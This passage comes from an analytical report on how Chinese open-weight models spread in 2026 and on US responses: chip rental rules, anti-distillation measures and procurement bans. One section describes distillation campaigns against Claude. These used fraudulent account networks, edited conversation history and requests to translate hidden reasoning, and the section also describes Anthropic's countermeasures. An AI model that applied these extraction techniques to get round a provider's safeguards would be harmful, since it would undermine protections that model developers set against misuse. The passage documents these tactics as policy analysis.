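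The Chinese part of the 2026 total is less certain. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reported that Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion of OpenRouter's 172 trillion tokens in the week of 5 October, and American models 18.97 trillion. That leaves 39% unassigned to either country. By the article's figures, Chinese models also gained about 29 trillion tokens in a week when the whole platform gained 6 trillion. The country counts probably cover only a list of leading models, so a model that enters the list adds its whole volume at once. The Chinese share is therefore likely to be more than half, and the weekly growth rate means very little.

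Open models' share of tokens has also grown on Vercel's AI Gateway, though it is lower there. They handled 56% of the platform's tokens in August 2026, their first majority there (Kitson 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

### Where the 46% came from

Chinese models' share of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter peaked at 46%, according to Quartz's account of a CNBC report of 7 July 2026 that used the platform's data. The share had been above 30% every week since 8 February. It averaged 11% over the previous twelve months and was 4.5% in the first half of 2025. The claim that spread that summer, that Chinese models had captured 46% of American companies' AI use, goes back to the CNBC report.

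The 46% figure is a peak weekly share of tokens among companies that use one platform, OpenRouter. Park, on the site Forkast, described it more loosely as "enterprise token volume", which suggests large corporations. But Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* points out that OpenRouter's users lean towards independent developers. By Ramp's count, only about 6% of American businesses that bought AI in mid-2026 paid for any platform of this kind, and nearly all of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

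That overlap can have a large effect. Suppose a company buys 80 million tokens directly from Anthropic and 20 million through OpenRouter, and half of the OpenRouter tokens go to DeepSeek. OpenRouter's data would show Chinese models with 50% of the company's usage, when the true share is 10%.

Higher numbers followed within weeks. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites Bloomberg for roughly 60% and the financial site GuruFocus for 63% in the first week of July. Fortune (2026) reported 58% in mid-July as a record, which conflicts with the 63% figure. A jump from 46% to 63% in about a week is possible but unlikely, and differences in which accounts count as American companies are a more likely explanation.

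The growth of agent use may explain the jump. OpenRouter's agent traffic overtook human traffic on 6 February, two days before the run of weeks above 30% began. Agents use many more tokens per task, which gave developers who had ignored prices a reason to look at them. The timing could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the companies were reacting to their bills more than to anything Chinese developers did that week.

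### Large companies are mostly still testing

Lindy, an American start-up that makes AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, told CNBC that the cost curve "crash[ed] to the ground". Fortune (2026) reported that Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, also said it was switching to Chinese models to save money.

Big companies have moved more slowly. In late August Scott Likens, chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, said open models were among his clients' top three topics, but "I don't see it at scale at this point". Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found several executives running trials. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear was working out which prompts would be cheaper on an open model, and did not worry much about Chinese political bias in technical work.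 Harman Kaur of the security company Tanium thought Chinese open models tended to perform better but did not know whether she wanted to offer them to customers. She was testing the American model Inkling.

Part of the delay would occur wherever the models came from, because a company must choose a model, find somewhere to run it, test it and perhaps retrain it before it saves any money. Rajeev Singh of Smartsheet, which makes work-management software, told Kulp that his company still used mostly Anthropic and Amazon models and saw open ones as a hedge against price rises.

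Even the companies most often named as adopters of Chinese models report modest use. Airbnb uses them in customer service, but according to Sinolytics, it told CNBC that its AI work runs primarily on American models. It described its use of Chinese models as "limited" and said it goes only through certified providers in the United States.

The survey results support the consultants' view. Menlo Ventures found that open models' share of enterprise usage rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending stayed at 4%. Over the same period, the leading laboratories' share of all enterprise AI spending rose from 50% to 69%. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so its interests are mixed. Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor that co-wrote the OpenRouter study, separately surveyed large companies. According to The Decoder, it found that more than a third preferred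 closed models and that the preference was growing. The firm's two studies don't contradict each other, because one covers developers on a routing platform and the other covers heads of corporate IT.

### Open models in scientific papers

Scientists have a reason to care about openness that most companies lack. A downloaded model stays the same, so others can use it to repeat an experiment. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) examined whether this had changed which models scientists use by searching 21.3 million full-text articles in the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus for the names of 98 language model families.

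"Solar" usually means sunlight rather than the model SOLAR, and a paper may mention GPT although its authors didn't use it. Dunivin therefore had to determine whether each name referred to a model and whether the authors had used that model. For each question, Dunivin coded 150 passages by hand and checked that DeepSeek's V4 Flash gave nearly the same answers. V4 Flash then labelled 1,500 passages per question, and Dunivin used those labels to train a smaller program to classify the whole collection. That program matched V4 Flash's labels 89% of the time on the harder question, whether the authors had used the model. Another filter removed statements such as those thanking ChatGPT for help with the writing. After these steps, 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 remained.

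About 60% of these papers use several model families, often to compare them, so including Qwen doesn't necessarily mean that anyone preferred it. Papers that use only one family are more revealing. Among these, the share using GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Open-weight families reached 44.0%, half of which was Qwen (3,544 papers, or 22.0%). Chinese families made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices, or roughly 27% of all single-family papers. Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%, while the French company Mistral's models stood at 0.8% and OpenAI's gpt-oss at 0.7%.

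The study compares papers by whether the first or last author works at a Chinese institution, has a Chinese name but works elsewhere, or has no visible link to China. It does not rank individual countries. The table gives the estimated chance that a single-family paper uses each kind of open model, adjusted for date and research field.

| First or last author | Chinese open model, 2023 | Chinese open model, 2026 | Other open model, 2026 |
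|---|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 2.2% | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| Chinese name, outside China | 0.6% | 15.4% | about the same as for no link |
| No visible link to China | 0.3% | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Researchers in China chose Chinese open models four times as often as researchers with no link to the country, but were slightly less likely to choose other open models. Dunivin argues that a preference for openness would have raised their use of both. Language, price, habit and access could all explain the difference, and the data aren't enough to separate their effects. Among papers with no Chinese link, the share using Chinese open models rose from 0.3% to 9.2% in three years, which domestic loyalty can't explain.

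The country results are seriously incomplete, because Dunivin could establish the authors' country for only 39.5% of the Qwen papers from 2026. Open models account for 35.8% of single-family papers with a known country, compared with 44.0% in the full set. Papers by authors with Chinese names were especially likely to lack a country that year, so the real concentration in China is probably greater than the table shows.

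Scientists also favor Alibaba's Qwen models, while developers on OpenRouter favor DeepSeek's. In the year to November 2025, OpenRouter processed 14.37 trillion tokens with DeepSeek's open models and 5.59 trillion with Qwen's. In papers from early 2026, which mostly describe work from around that time, Qwen leads DeepSeek by seven to one. Qwen comes in many small sizes that laboratories can run on their own computers. OpenRouter does not count that use, so its traffic figures alone badly understate Alibaba's reach.

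| Source | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Year to November 2025 | OpenRouter tokens | Chinese open models: 13.0% on average |
| Dunivin | January to June 2026 | Papers using one model family | Open models 44.0%; Chinese ones about 27% |
| Kitson | August 2026 | Vercel tokens | Open models 56% |
| Menlo Ventures | 2026 | Large and small companies' AI use | Open models 19% of usage, 4% of spending |
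| OpenRouter | Week of 23 November 2026 | OpenRouter tokens | Open models 78% |

### Asia, Africa and Latin America

Much less is known about adoption in the places where cheap, downloadable models might matter most. More than half of OpenRouter's usage in the 2025 study came from outside the United States, but the platform assigns users to a region by billing address, so a developer in Nairobi whose employer pays from London counts as European. Dunivin puts Brazil and Nigeria in the same group as Germany and the United States, as countries with no Chinese link.

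The limited evidence from Asia comes from Z.ai, which had more users in India than in the United States and sold far more installed models in Southeast Asia than anywhere else outside mainland China. Those sales came before it released the weights of GLM-4.5, so they are weak evidence about the spread of open weights.

None of the figures above gives a separate number for Africa or Latin America. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the phone, with no signal. Use like this doesn't appear in routing data or on any company's AI bill, whoever made the model. It is reasonable to expect Chinese models to do well where budgets are small and few governments ban them, but the figures above don't measure whether they do.

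### How many months behind

Demand for open models depends partly on how much quality buyers give up by choosing them. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on Artificial Analysis's index were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, reports that the best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much. It was two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and cost 30% as much.

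Gaps measured in points are hard to interpret, so researchers convert them into time. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which open models have trailed closed ones by an average of eight points, or about four months. In September the gap was five points, which would be around two and a half months if points and months kept the same proportion. The gap narrows when a strong open model comes out and widens again with the next closed one. September came just after the release of Kimi K3, so the gap was probably near a low point.

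Mozilla's own estimate uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the longest tasks a model can complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the task. The leading closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as the leading open ones. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so a gap of 1.74 times, or about 0.8 of a doubling, puts open models about 4.4 months behind. Open models have been doubling faster, every 3.9 months, and would catch up in about eleven months if both trends held. That projection rests on a small number of models and assumes that the closed laboratories don't speed up.

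Other estimates of the gap are longer. In July, Kyle Chan of Brookings estimated that Chinese models were six to nine months behind. US government tests put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and GLM-5.2 about six. On hacking, Epoch found a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, which may make lagging models look closer than they are, so a range of four to eight months seems fair. These estimates compare only released models, and the gap to the models that laboratories have not released is unknown.

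### What openness itself caused

Price would have produced much of this growth on its own. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.28 per million output tokens, and Claude Opus 4.8 costs $25, about 89 times as much. A model that is a few months behind but that cheap would attract agent developers even if its weights were secret. Chinese models can also be cheap without being open. Alibaba sells the closed Qwen4-Max for $4.50 per million output tokens, about what the open GLM-5.2 cost in July ($4.40).

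Openness alone is not enough to get scientists to use a model. Llama, Mistral and gpt-oss can all be downloaded, but scientific papers show that scientists either moved away from them or never took them up.

Open weights do seem to be a condition for some buyers. Airbnb's rule about American providers would exclude any Chinese model that only its developer could serve. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that many users choose paid hosting companies to keep their data in the United States. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that interest in open models comes mainly from regulated businesses, such as banks and hospitals, that need to keep data in-house, and from businesses with enough traffic for costs to matter. Only the regulated businesses need the weights to be open, but open weights can also help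 the others get the low price they need by letting hosts compete.

American firms' distrust of American laboratories also plays a part. Nolan mentions companies that want assurance that their data won't train a competing product, and Nowlan worried that a laboratory might launch a rival to his software. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, quoted by 许 in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*, thinks firms increasingly want cheaper AI that they can control and customise, and that among the open models now available this often means Chinese ones. If he is right, these firms wanted open models and chose Chinese ones because the American ones were weak. Meta's return to open release will test this, because a good American alternative should take a large share of those customers. Meta released a small open model in August 2026 and the much larger Muse Spark Open in October.

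A cleaner test would compare American companies' use of two Chinese models, one open and one closed, released in the same month and similar in price and quality. It would also need a matching American pair, because some buyers want open weights from any developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the open Chinese model gets 12% of these companies' tokens and the closed one 4%, while the open American model gets 9% and the closed one 7%. Publishing the weights then adds 8 points for the Chinese developer and 2 for the American one. The 2 points reflect buyers' general demand for control, and the other 6 are the extra gain that the credibility explanation predicts for a distrusted developer. If the two gains were about equal, distrust of China would have added nothing.

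Matching on price hides part of the effect of openness, because hosts competing to serve the same weights push the price down. The comparison should therefore be run both with and without price matching.

If a developer sells a model first and publishes it later, demand for the same model can also be compared before and after its release. Kimi K3 was a closed service for eleven days, but Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers on the third day, so its early sales are a poor measure of demand. GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released to subscribers in November and promised to publish later, may allow a better comparison.

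OpenRouter could run most of this now, because it records the model, host, price and billing region of every request. But it would miss companies that buy through a contract with Amazon or Microsoft, which are likely to include many of the most cautious buyers.

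## What open weights do to chip controls, distillation rules and bans on Chinese models

In 2026, American companies were running more and more Chinese models while officials in Washington were trying to hold back the firms that developed them. Chip controls limit the computing power Chinese firms can use to train models and serve them to customers. Measures against distillation are meant to stop those firms from copying American models. Procurement bans and some broader proposals restrict who may use a Chinese model once it exists. Publishing a model's weights gets around each of these restrictions at a different point.

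| What the measure acts on | Main examples | Status | Where published weights get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and serving | Export controls on chips, including a rule on renting them remotely | The rental rule took effect on 19 November 2026 | Companies outside China can serve the finished model on their own chips |
| Copying | Anthropic's technical defences | In place by October; no federal rule on distillation by the middle of that month | Anyone can train on the open model's answers |
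| Use by government | China FIREWALL Act; section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | First bill introduced on 1 October; defence bill still before Congress in early December | Private companies can carry on, and a renamed model may hide its origin |
| Use by everyone | Sanctions, liability for hosts, more Entity List entries | Discussed or threatened; no general ban by mid-October | Existing copies keep working, and self-hosting is hard to detect |

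### Copying K3 and running it

Kimi K3's files total 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison, and take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. If one organisation started with a copy, and everyone who had a copy passed on another every three and a half hours, there would be more than a thousand copies after a day and a half. Those copies would still work if Moonshot deleted K3 from Hugging Face or a court ordered the site to remove it.

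Running a copy is much harder. The weights have to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. K3 needs at least nine chips with 192 gigabytes each. Servers usually hold eight, and their combined 1,536 gigabytes is 24 too few, so the practical minimum is two servers. The spare memory is useful because the chips must also store conversations in progress. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip per hour, 16 chips cost about $560,000 a year.

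Chips therefore limit who can run K3 much more than who can use it, because hosts sell access at $3 per million input tokens. Chips don't limit who can run small models. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, for example, fits on a single graphics card when compressed.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for years Chinese firms could legally rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, decided in 2009 that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. But exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in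 China, even outside China, according to guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May. Moonshot, for example, would have needed a licence to put its own Nvidia servers in Malaysia, but it could rent time on another company's servers there.

BIS closed most of this gap in November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of a few years ago, counts for roughly 16,000,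 so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Data centres networked to work as one count as a single data centre.

Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) also reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese customers must identify their end users.

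The threshold restricts training much more than serving. Sixteen of Nvidia's 192-gigabyte chips, enough to hold K3, amount to less than 5% of the threshold. A Chinese start-up could still rent enough capacity abroad to serve a modest number of customers, unless other Chinese firms had used up the data centre's allowance, but it could hardly train a successor to K3 there. This matches the rule's stated aim, quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, to "undermine the ability" of such companies to train advanced models on American chips.

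The rule does not apply to an American host that downloads K3 and serves American customers, because no Chinese company is using the chips. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" Chinese companies, and a host that shares its revenue with Moonshot could arguably be working for it, but probably isn't, since it is serving its own customers. This would be less clear if Moonshot sent its own overseas subscribers to that host. There is little such doubt about hosts of DeepSeek's models, because its licence requires nothing from them.

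Controls on serving thus give Chinese developers an extra reason to release their weights. If a firm can't rent enough chips abroad to serve its model, it can publish the weights and let others run the model there, on chips that Washington is trying to keep from the firm. This is the compute-shortage explanation for open release, and US controls add to the shortage.

American export law has never done much about published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts that the Biden administration created a control on the weights of certain closed models in January 2025 but exempted published weights. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework containing this control, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it.

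### Did Moonshot copy Fable 5?

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot launched K3, the White House science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of using large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model. He also alleged that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs were used to train K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether the timing made this possible.

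Because of the government's order, Fable was available only from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so it could have collected Fable's answers for only about 18 days. That is too little time to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch, but the last stage of training, when a developer teaches a nearly finished model to reason and use tools, needs far less data and time.

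A prepared distiller could have used those days well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that when the company released a new Claude model during an alleged campaign by MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it alleges that Chinese laboratories get round this by using resellers with large networks of fraudulent accounts, including one network of more than 20,000.

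Moonshot was also under suspicion before Fable existed. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If that is true, K3 might have been trained partly on output from older Claude models and not on any from Fable. The average is under 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could reach, so most of the accounts could have looked normal.

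China's government rejected the July accusation and insisted that the country's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Neither this denial nor one from Moonshot would do much to settle the matter, because published weights come without the training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it included Claude's answers. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

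Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, accepts that distillation explains some of Chinese laboratories' progress, but argues that the narrow gap between K3 and the best American models makes it much harder to credit distillation alone. That is a good answer to the claim that Chinese firms only copy, but not to the narrower charge, since Moonshot could have built most of K3 itself and still improved the model's coding with answers it was not allowed to collect.

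### Anthropic's defences and the copies they don't cover

Distillers mostly want the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. To measure its value, Anthropic trained models on records from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a model trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems, while one trained on summaries of it solved 71.8%. Training on the full reasoning instead of summaries therefore reduced failures by about 30%.

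In October 2026 Anthropic described how it now protects those records. API accounts opened after 31 August can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation before sending it back to Anthropic's newest large models. Such edits had let distillers try repeatedly to extract the hidden reasoning. Older Claude models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones. A detection system blocks requests such as those asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language, and it wrongly blocks fewer than one harmless request in a thousand. Anthropic lowers the usage limits of accounts that keep trying and, since 24 September, has charged them for the blocked requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

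Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the amount of harvested data fell by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic can count only the extraction it notices, and a copy trained on less data is not necessarily weaker. If a laboratory used to collect 100 million tokens of reasoning but needed only 5 million, a 90% cut would still leave it with more than enough, at 10 million, while a 99% cut would leave it with 1 million and weaken the copy.

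Anthropic says its defences also cost it meaningful revenue, because it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It points out that distillers are customers, so a company earns more by letting them continue. If other American developers and cloud platforms don't adopt similar measures, distillers can move to a less protected model.

Open models are the least protected from distillation. Anyone who runs K3 on rented chips can read all of its reasoning, with no account that can be banned and no filter to get past. If Moonshot did improve K3 with Claude's answers, publishing the weights gave part of Claude's ability to everyone who downloaded them, including people Anthropic would never accept as customers. Anyone with the weights can then train smaller models on K3's answers, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5. Each copy probably loses some of that ability, but Anthropic's defences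 do nothing to stop the later copies.

Distillation bothers closed developers more when the copy is open. If a Chinese firm distils Claude and keeps the copy on its own servers, only one competitor gains an advantage, and Anthropic's worry is mainly commercial. An open copy is also permanently outside the original's safeguards. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models, and worries that such models reach the public without proportionate protection against misuse. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but on this point its interest and the public's could easily coincide.

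The federal government had done little about distillation itself by the autumn. A White House memo in April called the Chinese campaigns "adversarial". *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) links that description to the administration's later threats of sanctions. But Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had put no laboratory on the Entity List over distillation, and the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy on it. David Sacks suggested that the companies' own defences might make government action less urgent.

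### Keeping Chinese models out of government

Congress has concentrated on the government's own use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern". Agencies would have to remove such models from existing systems, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Zhou notes that the bill also covers software built on the models. An American company could therefore lose federal customers for building its product on a Chinese model, even if the product runs entirely on American servers.

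Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill is narrower in that it applies only to the Defense Department, but broader in what it covers. It names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai (as Zhipu AI), MiniMax and five other Chinese companies, and includes "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from a listed company's model by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for the defence bill on 3 December, according to the Washington Sun article *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

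The clause on derivatives deals with renamed models, the problem that Cursor's customers ran into, but the word "substantially" is hard to apply. Harvey's Tenet, which started from K3's weights, would clearly count. Inkling would be a harder case because it used data from Kimi K2.5 only in the last phase of its training. Counting it as a derivative would require the Pentagon to refuse a model that Americans built as an alternative to Chinese ones, while exempting it would let contractors avoid the ban by distilling a Chinese model instead of retraining it. In either case, officials would usually rely on what the seller told them, since a model trained on another model's answers contains no reliable record of their source.

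Private companies could keep using Chinese models under either bill, but Zhou expects a chilling effect on firms that sell to federal agencies or work in regulated industries. That is plausible, because a software company with some government customers would rather maintain one version of its product than two.

### A ban for everyone

Officials have also considered making it harder for ordinary companies to use Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) cites a July 2026 Axios report that they were looking at regulatory pressure, procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings as alternatives to an outright ban. In 2025 the Commerce Department had examined adding several laboratories to the Entity List. The article says that listing would effectively block American access without a licence, but Z.ai is already on the list and Databricks' customers still use its GLM models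 heavily.

Sanctions would be much stronger, because American companies generally may not do business with a sanctioned firm. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". It also reports an idea to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

One argument for a ban is the fear of hidden behaviour, which no test of the weights can fully remove. Another is retaliation, since a firm has less to gain from copying an American model if it expects to lose American users for doing so. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objects to open weights more broadly. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports his view that they are "inherently decelerationist", because free models discourage investment in better ones, and that a world dominated by them would end with the state providing AI. *Open Models, Closed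 Minds* rejects both claims as misunderstanding how markets create value. The claim about investment has some force for the firms that train leading models, since Kotasthane and colleagues also saw free models limiting what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. But a ban on Chinese weights alone would remove only part of that pressure, because Meta, OpenAI and others publish models too.

Opponents of a ban were better organised. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signed an industry letter on 24 July. It argued that open systems "make advanced AI more accessible, adaptable and widely available", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). OpenAI joined the campaign, and Lawfare counts more than 230 supporting companies and organisations besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models,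 and Microsoft rents out machines to run them on, so both would lose business under broad restrictions. OpenAI's support is more surprising, because a ban on Chinese models would remove some of its cheapest competitors, but it also publishes weights of its own, which a loosely written ban might have covered.

Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, reported on a letter in which nearly 200 companies warned that a ban would kill hundreds of start-ups and leave the market to Anthropic. Many of these start-ups depend on cheap models for their margins. The prediction about Anthropic is less certain, because Meta's Muse Spark Open and other American open models have since come out and could take some of the displaced business.

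Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all models, open and closed, and measures to slow China's AI development, above all by withholding chips. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a similar position on testing, calling a ban a terrible idea but arguing that open models should have the same duties as closed ones. Neither proposal addresses in much detail what to do about a developer in Beijing that ignores an American testing rule. An American agency could not stop Moonshot publishing, so it would have to act against those hosting its models, which would turn the testing rule into a selective ban.

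Just Security warns against shutting down American open-weight development, because governments, universities and start-ups that cannot train their own models would build on Chinese ones instead.

A ban on Chinese models would be much easier to enforce for K3 than for a small Qwen model that anyone can copy and run on a laptop. K3 needs two servers of the latest chips, which few companies own, so most would need a host. The hosts are well-known businesses with lawyers, and they would comply. A ban could therefore remove the strongest Chinese models from most American offices fairly quickly, but they would remain available to hobbyists, to self-hosting companies willing to break the law, and to everybody abroad. It would hardly affect an attacker who wanted K3 for hacking.

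An American ban on Chinese models would affect developers differently depending on their licences. Moonshot would lose whatever American hosts now pay it, while DeepSeek, which earns nothing from them, would lose reach but no hosting income. Both would lose the wary American customers whom open weights had won over. According to the credibility explanation, winning such customers is one of the main benefits of publishing weights. If foreign buyers will neither download a distrusted firm's models nor use its hosted service, the firm may as well close its models, unless it wants the attention or has something else to sell.

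Washington could also compete with Chinese models instead of banning them. Zhou describes Nvidia's backing for Reflection AI, an American start-up that released Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters, in early October. Nvidia had already invested about $800 million and was discussing closer involvement. It earns more when more people run models on its chips, so the complement explanation applies here too.

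### Whether the chip controls failed

Chinese laboratories have produced strong models after four years of chip controls, which critics take as proof that the controls don't work. A Lawfare article calls it a fallacy that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead. *Open Models, Closed Minds* recommends that Washington abandon export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs. K3 is the best evidence for the critics' view. Chan says many people outside China had not expected Chinese hardware to produce models that big.

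But K3 may not have been built on Chinese hardware. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports an official's claim that Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips to build it, which Nvidia's boss disputed. If the official was right, the controls leaked, and better ones might have delayed K3. If the official was wrong, a Chinese company can get close to the frontier without those chips, which is far worse for the controls. Neither side is a reliable source on this, because the accusation helps the administration defend its policy and Nvidia has an interest in selling chips.

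The rules on direct sales have also changed. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of chips comparable to Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind the best, to case-by-case review. Because the controls have been incomplete and have changed over time, it is hard to say what consistent controls would have achieved.

Defenders of chip controls say that the controls delay each generation of Chinese models, though they were never going to stop them altogether. There are signs that computing capacity is scarce. Moonshot stopped taking subscribers when K3 came out, and Z.ai raised prices because it was short of capacity. The most specific evidence is in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 article in The Business Times. It reported, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot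 expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

A rough calculation shows the effect of such a delay. It assumes that each new Kimi flagship arrives 4.4 months behind the best closed model, which is Mozilla's estimate for open models in general, and that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. With a new flagship every six months, Kimi is 10.4 months behind just before the next one, and the leading closed model can then do tasks nearly four times as long. With a flagship once a year, Kimi is 16.4 months behind, and the ratio is about eight. Buyers who need the newest abilities would leave well before then, though those who want a cheap model for customer service might never notice the delay.

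The forecast applies only if Moonshot loses that access entirely, but the November rule allows some rented capacity below the threshold and licences above it. The rule may also change. ABC News reports that President Trump suggested Commerce had held back earlier restrictions on a chip supplier to avoid a "blow up" with China. On the day BIS announced the rule, he left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Moonshot might also find chips in China or use its existing ones more efficiently. The next year should show whether the forecast was right, although a flagship released before mid-February would be weak evidence, because many data centres don't need licences until then.

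In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". The K3 example suggests that controls have a better chance with chips than with the weights. Controlling the file is hopeless because it can be sent abroad in an afternoon, whereas advanced chips in large numbers are scarce, expensive and heavy, and only a few companies make them. The US government can also negotiate with an American developer about what to release before publication, but only Beijing can do this with a Chinese developer.

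Chip controls also work by delaying Chinese laboratories, and open release makes that delay both more valuable to Washington and harder to maintain. When a Chinese laboratory publishes a model's weights, users everywhere get the model at about the same time, so a six-month delay in training holds all of them back. But if Meta or Reflection AI publishes an equally good model in the meantime, the same users can get it, and restrictions on Chinese firms' access to chips don't apply to either company.
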